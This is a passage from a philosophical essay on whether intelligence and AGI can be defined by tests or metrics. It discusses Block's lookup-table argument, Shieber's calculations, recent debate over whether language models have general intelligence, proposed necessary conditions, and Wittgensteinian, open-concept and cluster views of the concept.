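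Suppose a prover claims that two large networks are different, and not the same network with its points relabelled. The verifier secretly picks one of the two at random, scrambles its labels and asks the prover which it was. A sufficiently powerful prover can always tell if the networks differ, but can only guess if they are the same, and will be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly in all *k* rounds is 1/2ᵏ, which is less than one in a million after twenty rounds. A verifier who sees twenty correct answers therefore has very little reason to doubt the claim, even without a deductive proof.

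Shieber treats the Turing test in a similar way. Suppose a system can respond sensibly in at most half of all possible conversations, and the tester draws *k* conversations at random. The probability that the system responds sensibly in more than three quarters of them is below e^(−*k*/16), which is about 1 in 500 for a hundred conversations and 1 in 10²⁷ for a thousand. Success on a random sample is therefore strong evidence about how the system would do in conversations the tester never tried. A memorizing machine is very unlikely to pass unless it has stored replies for a large share of everything the tester might have said.

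The number of things a tester might say grows very fast with the length of the conversation. Shieber calculates how soon it outruns any possible memory:

- **Storage.** He allows one bit for every cube with sides of 10⁻³⁵ metres, which gives 10¹⁰⁵ bits per cubic metre. The part of the universe that could affect us has a volume of at most 10⁷⁹ cubic metres, so it could hold 10¹⁸⁴ bits. He rounds this up to 10²⁰⁰.
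- **Length.** Each additional bit of conversation doubles the number of possibilities, and 2⁶⁷⁰ is roughly 10²⁰⁰. English carries about one bit per character, so the storage runs out after about 670 characters, or 140 words.
- **Time.** At 200 words a minute, 140 words take less than a minute.

The maximum length of the conversation barely depends on the physical limit on storage. A tighter limit on how much information a region of space can hold puts the universe's capacity at 10¹²⁰ bits, which shortens the conversation to about 400 characters. If the capacity were instead 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the machine could still converse for only about 800 words, or four minutes. Block had speculated that infinitely divisible matter might let the tapes fit inside a human head. Shieber answers that the tighter limit applies regardless of how finely matter can be divided.

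This deals only with pure memorization, and Shieber says that some other argument might still show that passing isn't sufficient. He adds that the test convinces only the person who asks the questions, because someone reading the transcript can't tell whether the questioner stuck to topics that the system handles well, as happens in a rigged demonstration.

Block also suggests a hybrid machine, with a much smaller table and some tricks like Weizenbaum's, that would do only as well as an ordinary distracted person. In McDermott's example of such a trick, the judge says "My name is Pradeep". The table needs a separate branch for every name the judge might have given, while a program that stores the name in a slot needs only one. But a few devices like this would barely reduce a number like 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰, and nobody has proposed a short list of tricks that would reduce it much. McDermott thinks that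 anyone who shrank the table enough without spoiling the conversation would have to solve the hard problems of AI research. The resulting program might well be unintelligent, but this would no longer be obvious, as it is with a table.

Whether premise 4 is true depends on whether the test is meant to analyse the concept of intelligence or only to sort the systems that could exist. If premise 3 is right, Block's machine refutes a purely behavioural analysis. But McDermott quotes the philosophers Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, who say that Turing's principle, that a machine thinks if it does well in his game, had to be true only in the actual world. On that reading, the size of the table is a good answer to Block, because a machine with a table that large will never take the test.

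Block also replies to the weaker claim. If the capacity and intelligence always went together in our world, some mechanism would presumably explain why, and we should identify intelligence with that mechanism. The capacity would then be only a sign of intelligence, but a sign that never failed would still correctly separate the intelligent systems in our world from the rest.

### Measuring the system as well as its answers

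A defender can also keep a defining set but drop the restriction to behaviour. Daniel Dennett suggested to Block that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly by a method that avoids an exponential explosion, in which each extra step multiplies the resources needed. Block answers that this concedes psychologism, since it sets a condition on the processing. He also finds the condition hard to state. If a system only has to postpone the explosion for long enough, some version of his machine might qualify. If it has to avoid the explosion altogether, people might not qualify, because our methods may only postpone it.

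Block also worried that such a condition would only patch one counterexample and that others would follow. He imagined a computer that predicts what you would type by calculating the paths of all the particles in your body. It doesn't need an exponentially growing table, but he thought it was arguably unintelligent, as was a machine that simulates your neurons. That judgment is much less obvious than the judgment that the table is unintelligent, and Shieber reports that Block told him in 2002 that this part of the paper went too far. Shieber doesn't regard a limit on storage as a patch, because it is a precise form of the requirement that a system mustn't have memorized its answers.

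*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* builds the size of the system into a number, which it calls intelligence density:

density = log₂ *N* / *C*

*N* is the number of independent outputs the system can produce in a domain. Two outputs are independent if knowing one doesn't help predict the other. *C* is the length in bits of a full description of the system, including its program and stored data. A system "knows" a domain if *N* grows without limit as the domain grows while *C* stays fixed.

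A multiplication table for single digits has 100 entries of about 7 bits each, so its density is log₂ 100 / 700, or about 0.01. The school method of multiplication needs that table and some rules for carrying, about 800 bits in all, and works for numbers of any length. There are about 10²ⁿ pairs of *n*-digit numbers, so its density is about 6.6*n*/800. This is 0.008 for single digits, slightly lower than the table's, but 0.8 for hundred-digit numbers, and it keeps rising with *n*. A table's density falls as the table grows, and is about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰ for a version of Block's machine with 10⁴⁰⁰ stored replies of 1,300 bits each.

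So the definition agrees with Block about the machine, but only because of *C*, which is a fact about the inside of the system. That supports his claim that outputs alone don't settle whether a system is intelligent. The paper does propose a behavioural check, which is to ask questions beyond the range that a system could plausibly have stored and see whether each step of the answer follows from the last by a regular rule. Passing that check is evidence about how the system works.

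The definition also has problems as a sufficient condition for intelligence. By its standard, a simple program that multiplies by the school method counts as knowing its domain, and so does every chess engine that works on boards of any size. Few people would call the multiplication program intelligent. The paper would answer that intelligence is relative to a domain and comes in degrees. That answer is consistent, but it means the definition can't give a plain yes or no about whether a system is intelligent.

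A source of truly random output is a harder case. It meets the criterion, as the paper concedes, because its outputs are independent and unlimited in number. The paper then appeals to whether the outputs are correct, but the formula doesn't include correctness. Anyone who adds it has to say what counts as correct in each domain.

### Inferring the method from the success

Ordinary benchmarks are much narrower than an hour of free conversation, so a system has more ways to do well on them without general intelligence. Herbert Roitblat builds on this in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, arguing that inferring a system's method from its success commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Even if any system with general intelligence would solve a benchmark's problems, a system that solves them may not have general intelligence. Similarly, a wet street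 doesn't prove that it has rained, because a street-cleaning lorry may have just gone by.

Roitblat is right about the logic, and this refutes the claim that a benchmark score *proves* general intelligence. But we often reason from a result to its likely cause without claiming a proof. If the roofs and cars are wet as well as the street, rain explains this better than a lorry does, and it is reasonable to believe that it rained. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation. It can go wrong, and new evidence can overturn it, but it isn't a fallacy. To challenge such an inference, a critic has to offer an explanation at least as good.

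In a 1970s exchange recounted by Shieber, James Moor held that passing the Turing test would be good evidence of thought. Douglas Stalker replied that a better explanation for passing was that the machine was following a computational procedure. Moor answered that intelligence was at least as good an explanation. The two explanations compete only if following a procedure can never amount to thinking, which is the question they were arguing about.

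Shieber doubts that we can rank the explanation "it is intelligent" against "it is looking up the replies" without assuming the answer. His own calculation suggests that we can, because it makes the lookup explanation extremely improbable whether or not lookup could be intelligent.

A much smaller test shows what this kind of reasoning can and can't establish. Suppose a system correctly adds twenty pairs of five-digit numbers drawn at random. A system that had memorized one per cent of the roughly 8 billion possible pairs, and could do nothing else, would have a 1 in 10⁴⁰ chance of getting all twenty right. A system that carries digits would get them all right every time. The result is therefore overwhelming evidence for carrying over memorization, but it isn't evidence for a mathematician over a pocket calculator, since both would get all twenty right.

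Roitblat's objection is therefore strongest against a fixed benchmark with published answers, because a system that has already seen the answers would do as well as one that works them out. New questions rule out that explanation, but they don't rule out narrow methods that could also answer them, such as a short program that has passed IQ tests. To rule out those methods, a tester has to set tasks that they can't do, which is why Turing let his interrogator move from a sonnet to addition to a chess problem.

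## Whether any test must be passed

Turing didn't think a machine had to pass his test to think. He remarked that a man pretending to be a machine would do very badly, because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away at once. That failure wouldn't show that the man can't think.

Passing a test isn't necessary for intelligence if something intelligent fails it. Such a counterexample is usually easier to find than an unintelligent system that passes, because an ordinary person or animal will do. Every test presents questions and accepts answers in particular forms, and there could always be an intelligent system that can't perceive the questions, can't answer in the required way or won't cooperate.

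A defender can reply that such a system has the ability and merely can't show it. A blind person, for example, can take a printed test in Braille. But this reply changes the condition from "passes this test" to "would pass a fair version of this test", and someone has to decide which versions are fair. A Braille version clearly is, but a maze given to an octopus in place of a vocabulary test is a different test. Better candidates for a necessary condition are therefore abilities that testers could measure in many ways, such as using language, learning quickly, acting through a body and setting one's own goals.

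### Language and memory

Octopuses learn to open jars, and infants work out that kicking makes a mobile move, without language. If that is intelligence, language isn't necessary for it. Someone who thinks language is necessary for *general* intelligence can answer that neither octopuses nor infants have it. This is harder to say about adults who have lost nearly all their language through a stroke, because some of them can still do arithmetic, play chess and reason about causes.

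These adults all learned to speak as children, though, so they don't show that anyone could have become so capable without language. Language might be necessary for acquiring general intelligence but not for keeping it. Anyone who proposes a necessary condition has to say which of the two it is necessary for, because an injury late in life shows only what a person needs to keep their intelligence.

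After an operation for epilepsy in 1953, Henry Molaison, known in research papers as H.M., could form almost no lasting memories of new facts and events. In 1955 he scored 112 on an intelligence test whose average is 100. On a test of how many new facts he could learn in a week, he would have scored close to zero. So learning facts quickly isn't necessary for the intelligence Molaison still had. He could still learn some skills. Over three days he got better at tracing a star while watching his hand in a mirror, though he didn't remember having practised. His case is therefore consistent with a weaker condition, that an intelligent system must be able to learn *something*.

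### The claim that general intelligence has arrived

In the *Nature* commentary "Does AI already have human-level intelligence?", Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that the language models behind chatbots already have general intelligence. They make much of their case by rejecting conditions that others treat as necessary.

Chen and his co-authors define general intelligence as "sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities", in a passage quoted by Salvaggio (2026) in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*. They use clear examples to establish what counts as sufficient: humans have general intelligence and a pocket calculator doesn't. They hold that no single test is definitive, for machines or for people, and that evidence accumulates. Erika Johnson, in the University of California's account of their commentary, describes three levels of evidence.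 The lowest includes basic literacy and adequate conversation, the next includes gold-medal results in olympiads and doctoral-level problems, and the highest requires revolutionary discoveries. Chen and his co-authors think the best models have reached the first two levels, and they don't require the third because hardly any human reaches it.

ZDNet Korea's *튜링테스트는 통과했지만…AI가 사람처럼 생각할 필요가 있을까* reports an argument that general intelligence doesn't require perfection, the ability to do everything, likeness to humans or superhuman performance. An octopus can control its eight arms separately and many insects see light that we can't, but general intelligence requires neither ability. EuroZprávy.cz's *Je hotovo. Umělá inteligence dosáhla lidské úrovně, tvrdí část vědců* reports another part of the same argument, that a definition requiring expertise in every field would exclude Albert Einstein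 and Marie Curie.

Suppose a definition sets a standard in each of ten fields, and one person in ten meets the standard in any given field. If abilities in different fields were unrelated, only one person in ten billion would meet all ten standards, and about eight billion people are alive. Abilities tend to go together, so more people would qualify, but the definition would still exclude almost everybody.

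Definitions become this demanding when they require one system to match the combined achievements of many people. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) asks what about our minds enabled us to invent quantum mechanics. That is a good question about the species, but only a few physicists invented quantum mechanics, so a person doesn't need that ability to be intelligent.

Critics of the commentary sometimes propose necessary conditions too. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus mainly argue that benchmark scores aren't sufficient evidence of general intelligence. But they also write that general intelligence "would presumably entail strong benchmark performance", which would make it a necessary condition. Whether they are right depends on the benchmark. Most adults would do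 badly on doctoral-level physics questions, and a brilliant physicist who read only Mandarin would do badly if the questions were in English.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues care most about flexibility, generality and reliability, which are more plausible requirements. But people have false memories and fall for illusions, often with great confidence, so perfect reliability can't be necessary for intelligence. Anyone who requires a lesser degree of reliability has to say how much.

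### A body and goals of one's own

Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes the commentary's argument that intelligence doesn't require a body. People would ascribe intelligence to a disembodied alien that talked to us by radio, or to a brain in a vat. Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesized speech, and this didn't make him less intelligent.

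Will Conner objects in a comment on the same page that Hawking did have a body, and that we might call the alien intelligent without thinking it *generally* intelligent. Hawking also grew up able to move, so his case shows at most that someone can keep general intelligence after losing most of their ability to move.

Conner adds that people who insist on a body don't require a human one, since many of them call some molluscs intelligent. They think a general intelligence has to receive feedback from its surroundings and adapt to it. The radio alien meets that condition, because it hears our replies and can adjust what it transmits next. So the alien is a counterexample to requiring a body but not to requiring feedback. A chatbot also gets feedback, at least from the person typing, so requiring feedback excludes much less than requiring a body.

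On autonomy, the commentary concedes that language models don't form independent goals or act unprompted as humans do. It compares them to the Oracle of Delphi, understood as a system that gives accurate answers only when asked. This example is less convincing than the alien. If all we know about the oracle is that its answers are accurate, it could be a stored-answer machine, which most people consider unintelligent. If it instead works its answers out, then to answer a hard question it would have to decide what to find out first and what to try when an approach failed. It would be setting goals of a kind, although someone else chose the question. The oracle therefore counts against requiring a system to act on its own initiative, but not against requiring it to set intermediate goals.

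The commentary answers the complaint that language models need far more data than children do by comparing two chess masters who play equally well, though one took ten years to reach that level and the other took one. But if, as Wang thinks, the rate of improvement is closer to what people mean by intelligence, the faster learner is more intelligent, and the comparison works only by assuming that speed of learning doesn't matter. Amnesia is a better example because a person with amnesia may still be able to reason but be unable to learn new facts at any speed. In another comment on Daily Nous, David Duffy likens a language model that can't recall earlier conversations to a patient with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, and says that such deficits don't mean that someone lacks general intelligence.

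### Human tasks as the standard

The commentary starts from a common informal definition of general intelligence: "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". When critics point out that some of those tasks require a body, the reply is that they have an anthropocentric bias, meaning they wrongly treat humans as the measure of everything. Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, finds this puzzling because the definition itself takes humans as the measure. The disembodied alien has no motor control, so it might be brilliant and still not qualify.

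The words "almost all" could allow motor control as an exception, or the word "cognitive" could exclude it. But anyone who sets tasks aside in either way needs a reason that doesn't depend on which systems they hope to include. Suppose that a system can do 80 out of 100 human tasks. If its supporters declare 15 of the 20 tasks it fails to be non-cognitive, its score rises to 80 out of 85, or 94 per cent, without any change in the system, and "almost all" begins to sound right.

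The definition by breadth and depth avoids the contradiction because it doesn't mention human tasks. But it still uses humans as its clearest example, and someone has to say which human abilities make them an example. The alien can qualify if those abilities are mathematics, language and practical reasoning, but not if they include finding one's way around an unfamiliar kitchen.

Vannacci's *Intelligenza umana e LLM* describes his letter to *Nature*, which argues that a human mind and a language model aren't directly comparable. One reason to think so is that people formed the concept of intelligence from human minds. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, in a comment on Daily Nous, argues that we credit other people with intelligence because we think they produce their answers in roughly the way we do, so knowing that an answer came from an unaided human is relevant evidence. This is a good reason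 to draw different conclusions from the same score, but it doesn't make being human, or thinking as humans do, necessary for intelligence. Maudlin himself says that the inference would be much more plausible for an evolved silicon-based alien than for a computer.

### Twelve proposed requirements

One way to avoid human tasks is to look for requirements at a much lower level. In *Foundational Requirements for Artificial General Intelligence*, Šprogar (2025, since revised) proposes twelve requirements that any system with human-level general intelligence must meet. Each requirement has one test, and a system must pass all twelve. The system receives a stream of inputs, each a row of ten 0s and 1s, and has to predict the next. In the test of generalization, it learns from patterns that move one place to the right at each step. It then gets a new pattern, 0001001000, and passes if it predicts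 0000100100. A system that has only memorized the earlier patterns has no basis for that prediction.

Šprogar also tried to defeat his own tests. He built a learner from a small neural network, statistics on which bits tend to follow which, and a built-in preference for explaining changes as shifts. After he tuned it against its failures, it passed all twelve tests, yet he says it is "not intelligent in any meaningful sense". So passing isn't sufficient, and he never claimed that it was. He suggests that an unintelligent system that truly met the requirements, rather than just passing the tests, would refute his hypothesis, but it would show only that the requirements aren't sufficient. To refute the claim that they are necessary, a critic needs a generally intelligent system that fails one of them.

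Humans may be such a system. One requirement is that two copies of a system with different histories must never become indistinguishable in their behaviour. A memory of 1,000 bits can be in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states, but a sequence of 101 ten-bit inputs has 2¹⁰¹⁰ possible histories. At least two of those histories must therefore leave the memory in the same state. From then on, the two copies will behave identically if they are deterministic, which is another requirement. Šprogar acknowledges that the same reasoning applies to a fixed memory of any size. If a human brain has finite storage, people don't meet the requirement exactly. He answers that brains never return to exactly the same physical state, but the requirement is about differences that eventually show in behaviour.

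Another requirement is that the system learn a repeating sequence only if no bit is on twice in a row, because a neuron can't fire again immediately after firing. A system that met the other eleven requirements but could also learn a sequence in which one bit stayed on would fail. Yet an extra ability seems very unlikely to stop a system from being generally intelligent.

Šprogar also requires a system to start without knowledge of its environment. He thinks human brains plausibly start this way, whereas language models don't. But an exact copy of an adult's brain, assembled overnight, could answer every question the adult could and would still fail this requirement because of its origin. Nobody can check the requirements directly on people either, because that would mean inspecting and comparing the internal states of their brains.

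### Generalizing from one example

Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, states the underlying difficulty plainly: human intelligence is the only general intelligence we can study. Every property that all humans share is then consistent with being necessary, including warm blood. Bakshi tries to separate real requirements from human accidents with four criteria:

- any general intelligence would need the property, and not only humans;
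- it doesn't follow from another property on the list;
- it belongs to a level of description, such as the computational or the institutional, that no other entry captures;
- at least two independent fields or theories support it.

These criteria narrow thirty candidates to twenty-three, among them causal reasoning, embodiment, cultural transmission and the ability to connect symbols to things in the world. Bakshi argues that none of the twenty-three reduces to another, so progress on one doesn't by itself bring progress on the rest.

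Bakshi's argument depends mainly on the criterion of necessity, which is too easy to meet. A property meets it if a system without that property could not acquire competence in "some non-trivial class of domains". Colour vision seems to qualify, since a person without it can't learn to match paints or judge by eye whether fruit is ripe. Yet colour-blind people have general intelligence. Bakshi could call those domains trivial, but would then need a way to tell which domains matter.

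Requiring independent support doesn't solve the problem either. The evidence comes from AI research, anthropology, law and economics. The last three study humans and human institutions, so the fields' agreement is good evidence about humans but much weaker evidence about anything else. For example, Bakshi points out that a system whose symbols have no connection to the real world couldn't be a witness or sign a contract, but an infant can't do those things either.

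Bakshi's argument that the properties are independent also supports the view that they aren't all necessary. To show that causal reasoning doesn't bring embodiment with it, Bakshi describes a system that reasons flawlessly about causes and has never had a body. If such a system is possible and would be generally intelligent, a body isn't necessary. Bakshi accepts that the evidence doesn't rule out general intelligence in a disembodied system, and also leaves open whether curiosity is necessary. Embodiment and curiosity both remain on the list, although the first criterion for inclusion is that a property be necessary.

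Although we have a sample of only one species, people differ enough to rule out some proposed requirements for general intelligence. People blind from birth show that sight isn't necessary even for acquiring it. Helen Keller acquired it with very little sight or hearing, having lost both before she was two. But human cases can't establish a requirement, because a property every human has might still be missing in an intelligent machine or alien.

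### What the counterexamples leave standing

A counterexample to each candidate doesn't show that nothing is necessary for intelligence. Suppose the radio alien has no body, speaks only when we ask it something, and quickly learned English from our broadcasts. If all four cases below count as intelligent, none of the four abilities is necessary.

| | Language | Body | Sets its own goals | Learns quickly |
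|---|---|---|---|---|
| Octopus | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Infant | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Person with severe amnesia | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Radio alien | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Every column contains a "no", but every system has at least two of the four abilities, so these cases don't refute a requirement to have at least two. A concept that requires enough features from a list, but no particular one, is a cluster concept. This requirement is easy to meet, however. A fruit fly meets it with three, since it has a body, seeks out food and can learn within minutes to avoid a smell that comes with an electric shock.

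Some conditions are certainly necessary. For example, anything intelligent must vary its behaviour with its circumstances, unlike a recorded announcement, which is the same whatever happens. Kenny Easwaran, in a comment on Daily Nous, thinks it natural to read Turing as making the stronger claim that intelligence consists in behaviour well suited to a range of circumstances. Even a mathematician who ignores the world and thinks only about proofs meets the weaker condition, because her next step depends on what she has proved so far. That condition is not sufficient for intelligence, however, because a thermostat also meets it.

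If several weak conditions are each necessary, then meeting all of them is also necessary, and together they exclude more than any one does. But if even one of them is not necessary, the combined condition is not necessary either. If each condition on a list had an independent 90 per cent chance of being necessary, the probability that the whole list was correct would be about 28 per cent for twelve conditions and about 9 per cent for twenty-three.

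General intelligence also requires, by definition, competence in more than one kind of task or the ability to acquire it. A chess program fails this requirement, although it is sensitive to circumstances. To turn the requirement into a metric, someone has to decide which tasks count as different kinds, for instance whether chess and draughts are two kinds or one.

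## Whether intelligence is the kind of concept that has defining conditions

Anyone who looks for conditions met by all intelligent systems and no others assumes that the concept of intelligence has them. Many everyday concepts seem to have no such conditions. For example, people can tell games from other activities without being able to say what makes something a game.

A classical definition lists conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient. A concept can lack such a definition because the things it applies to resemble one another without sharing any single feature, because new cases keep forcing us to decide whether it applies, or because it has no sharp boundary. It may also lack one because its features occur together only through causes that usually link them, so any one feature can be missing. A concept can have several of these traits, but each creates a different problem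 for defining it by a set of metrics.

### Games and family resemblance

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), the Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein looks for something that all games share (the passage is reprinted in Futility Closet's *Family Resemblance*, 2020). Chess has a winner and a loser, but patience has only one player, and a child who throws a ball against a wall and catches it isn't competing with anyone. Ring-a-ring-a-roses is amusing but takes hardly any skill. Wittgenstein compares games to the members of a family, who may share a build, an eye colour or a way of walking without all having any one trait in common.

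If intelligence is like this, no definition can require every ability on a list, but one could require a certain number of them. American psychiatrists diagnose major depression when a patient has had at least five of nine listed symptoms for two weeks, including low mood or loss of interest. No single symptom is necessary. The rule allows 227 combinations, and two patients may share only one symptom. Yet, apart from some exclusions, meeting the rule is necessary and sufficient for the diagnosis. A concept of intelligence that worked the same way could be defined by a set of metrics, one for each ability, and a rule for how many abilities a system must have.

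Wittgenstein would probably have said that such a rule defined a different concept. He wrote that if someone drew a sharp boundary around "game", he couldn't accept it as the one he had always wanted to draw, because he hadn't wanted to draw one. The other person's concept would be related to his but not the same. He also thought that we explain what a game is by giving examples and expecting people to go on from them. Examples don't supply the complete list of features that a counting rule needs.

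Philosophers of art have objected to this way of thinking on the grounds that things may share a feature that isn't visible. Members of a family have common ancestors, which nobody would discover just by comparing their noses. Intelligent systems that behave very differently might likewise have something in common in how they work. So if we compare the behaviour of octopuses, infants and chess players and find no shared feature, we can't yet conclude that they have none.

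### Novels and open concepts

Weitz (1956), in *The Role of Theory in Aesthetics*, took Wittgenstein's idea further and argued that "art" can't have defining conditions because it is an open concept. By his definition, a concept is open if a new case could require us to decide whether to extend the concept to cover that case or to close the concept and invent another.

His example is a new book that, like recognized novels, tells a fictional story with characters and dialogue, but unlike them has no regular order of events and includes real newspaper reports. Critics who call it a novel are deciding to extend the concept rather than reporting that the book meets the existing conditions, because nobody had settled whether a novel could contain newspaper reports. People made the same kind of decision when they counted collages as paintings, and the opposite kind when they called a new work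 a mobile rather than a sculpture.

If intelligence is an open concept, a defining set could fit every case so far and still need changing when somebody builds a new kind of system. Before computers, nobody had to decide whether something that played brilliant chess and could do nothing else was intelligent. People who work on AI often complain that critics redefine intelligence whenever a machine succeeds at something. On Weitz's view, some of those changes could be reasonable decisions about unforeseen cases, although others might be prejudice.

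A fixed definition can cover unprecedented things, so the constant novelty of art doesn't make a set of defining properties logically impossible, contrary to what Weitz says. Every world record in the long jump is something nobody had done before, but "longer than every earlier jump that officials accepted" defines it exactly. *Weitz's Legacy* (2015) describes a common account in which later definitions of art refuted his argument by allowing for art's openness, and new definitions must now do the same. Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, also allows for machines of any design. To show that intelligence is an open concept, a critic would need a case that such a definition leaves undecided or gets wrong, not just the fact that new machines keep appearing.

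Weitz accepted that a concept can be closed for a special purpose. "Tragedy" is open, but "surviving Greek tragedy" is closed because we already have all the plays. A critic can list what those plays have in common, as long as the list isn't presented as a definition of tragedy. Boring's measurable intelligence is closed in much the same way, because it covers only people who take the tests.

### Blurred edges

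A concept can be vague even if it depends on a single feature. Whether a man is tall depends on his height, but no particular millimetre separates tall men from the rest. This leads to the ancient sorites paradox. A man of two metres is tall, and a tall man would surely still be tall if he were one millimetre shorter. After 500 such steps, the conclusion is that a man of one and a half metres is tall. That is false, so the reasoning must go wrong somewhere, but philosophers disagree about where. The same puzzle arises for intelligence on any test with enough questions, because one more wrong answer never seems to turn an intelligent system into an unintelligent one.

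Vagueness is a separate problem from family resemblance. The rule for diagnosing depression uses nine features but has an exact cut-off, whereas tallness depends only on height and has no exact cut-off. Intelligence could easily have both problems, since "able to learn" and "able to reason" are also vague. A rule that required a certain number of these abilities would still be vague unless each ability had an exact test.

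Any exact threshold for a vague concept is partly arbitrary, and the vaguer the concept, the more arbitrary the threshold. Suppose everyone agrees that systems scoring 70 or more on some test are intelligent and that systems scoring 50 or less are not, and nobody is sure about the rest. Any whole-number pass mark from 51 to 70 fits what people agree on, so choosing 60 over 61 is arbitrary. A pass mark of 90 would be a mistake, because it would exclude systems that everyone agrees are intelligent. Wittgenstein makes a similar point about drawing a sharp picture to match a blurred one. Several sharp rectangles could correspond to one blurred red rectangle, but if all the colours in the picture merge, a circle or a heart would do just as well as a rectangle.

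He also denies that "inexact" means "unusable", since nobody expects us to tell a joiner the width of a table to a thousandth of an inch. Exact thresholds can also be useful, even if they are partly arbitrary. Many countries let people vote at eighteen, although nobody thinks people acquire political judgement on that exact day. Similarly, a defining set with an exact pass mark could classify all the clear cases correctly and settle the doubtful ones by convention, but it would no longer match the everyday concept exactly.

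### Species and stable clusters

Wittgenstein's account doesn't require an explanation of why the features of games overlap, but the philosopher Richard Boyd thought that for some concepts there is such an explanation. *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) uses species to explain Boyd's idea of a homeostatic property cluster. The members of a species have similar bodies, genes and behaviour because they reproduce with one another, have common ancestors and are adapted to the same way of life. These causes keep the features together without making any one of them necessary, so a tiger born without stripes is still a tiger. The boundaries remain vague, since there are hybrids, but biologists can discover which features the causes hold together rather than just choosing which to list.

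If intelligence is a cluster of this kind, a set of metrics should cover both the abilities and the causes that keep them together. Reynolds applies this to the battery of tests that Hendrycks, Song and colleagues proposed for AGI. The battery covers ten abilities, weights each at 10 per cent and tests the system once. Reynolds objects that some abilities matter more than others and that a single round of testing can't show whether an ability is lasting or fragile.

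He bases the weights on how closely each ability correlates with general performance in humans and on a judgement about which abilities depend on which. An illustrative version gives reasoning a weight of 14 per cent and processing speed 6 per cent. He recommends also publishing an equally weighted score so that readers can see how much the weighting affects the result.

He then proposes three measures of stability, each running from 0 to 1:

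- **Does the pattern of strengths last?** Testers repeat the whole battery after a delay, with the questions reworded, or without tools such as a searchable database. They then calculate how well the new pattern of scores correlates with the old one. If every score fell by half, the pattern would be unchanged, so they also report how far the average has dropped.
- **Does the system remember what it learns?** Testers teach it something, test it at once, and test it again in fresh sessions after one, three and seven days. If it scores 80 per cent at first and then 60, 40 and 20, it has kept 75, 50 and 25 per cent of what it learned, and the measure is the average, 0.5.
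- **Does it correct its mistakes?** The system gets several attempts, usually five, with some feedback after each. If its error rate goes from 80 per cent to 50, 60, 30 and finally 20, it has removed three quarters of its errors. One eighth of all the movement was in the wrong direction, so the measure is 0.75 × 7/8, or about 0.66.

Reynolds combines the three scores by multiplying them and taking the cube root, so a high score in one can't fully make up for a low score in another. A system that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 gets about 0.55, compared with an ordinary average of 0.67.

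The repeated tests can also show whether a tool extends an ability or only hides the lack of it. In one of Reynolds's invented examples, two systems both score 80 per cent at retrieving information with all their supports in place, so a single test would rate them equal. When testers weaken those supports and then remove them, one system's score drops to 45 and then 20 per cent, while the other's drops only to 70 and then 65.

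The proposal adds something that a list of scores leaves out, but its details don't always fit its purpose. Reynolds objects that equal weights give too high a score to a system that can't store new memories. Yet his illustrative weights give storage only 7 per cent, so such a system, if perfect at everything else, would score 93, compared with 90 under equal weights. The first stability measure also fails for a system that is equally good at everything, because it has no relative strengths and weaknesses to correlate.

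The case of Henry Molaison, who could learn almost no new facts after his operation, is a more serious difficulty. Suppose he scored 0.9 on two of the measures and 0.01 on memory. His combined score would be 0.2, and Reynolds says that a score below 0.3 suggests a cluster that is "barely holding together". But Molaison's intelligence test showed that this description did not fit him. Multiplying the measures makes each of them close to a necessary condition, although no single feature of a cluster is supposed to be necessary.

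Reynolds uses invented data for all his examples, but he makes predictions that could turn out false. If two systems have similar ordinary scores but very different stability, the more stable one should do better in everyday use within six months. If it doesn't, he accepts that stability adds nothing. Machines also may not have such a cluster of abilities. In people, brain development, schooling and much else help keep abilities together. Engineers build machines differently, so what keeps memory and reasoning together in a person may have no counterpart in a chatbot.

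### Describing and evaluating

Philosophers call a concept "thick" if it both describes and evaluates. Calling someone "brave", for example, says how they behave in danger and also expresses approval of it. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, argue that intelligence is a thick concept, like health and well-being. To call behaviour intelligent is partly to call it desirable, so anyone defining intelligence has to decide which behaviour is desirable. People with different values can reasonably decide differently, and more research won't make them agree.

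Their survey of definitions of AGI supports this. OpenAI's definition refers to economically valuable work, which implies that other work counts for less. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar proposed a test in which a machine has several months to turn $100,000 into $1 million. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested one in which a machine must go into an ordinary American home and make coffee. The Google DeepMind researchers who graded AI systems by level left out physical tasks. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that physical tasks are no harder to test than others, and see the omission as valuing the mental above the physical. They don't consider value judgements a flaw in a definition, but they want them stated openly and more of the public involved in making them.

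Suppose a housekeeping robot scores 9 for housework and 2 for investing, and a trading program scores 1 and 10. One tester gives housework 70 per cent of the weight and investing 30 per cent, while another does the reverse. With a pass mark of 5, the first tester passes the robot with 6.9 and fails the program with 3.7. The second fails the robot with 4.1 and passes the program with 7.3. Neither tester has mismeasured anything. But both would give 8 to a third system that scores 8 for each task, so people with different values will sometimes agree.

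One reply is that we readily call people intelligent even when we think what they do is terrible. Calling a fraudster brilliant seems to be praise only in the way that calling a knife sharp is, for being good at something people often want to do. This reply is strong against the claim that "intelligent" expresses moral approval. It is weaker against the claim about metrics, because someone still has to choose what a system should be good at.

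A defender can also say that values affect which question we ask but not the answer. We care which mushrooms are poisonous because we value our lives, yet whether a given mushroom will kill us is a matter of fact. Likewise, once two people agree on the tasks and weights, they can measure whether a system passes. But people who ask whether a mushroom is poisonous all mean much the same thing, while people who ask whether a machine is intelligent may not. If they don't, they will choose different metrics. Each set could be a good definition of what its author meant by intelligence, but none would define it for everyone.

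### Larger than a person

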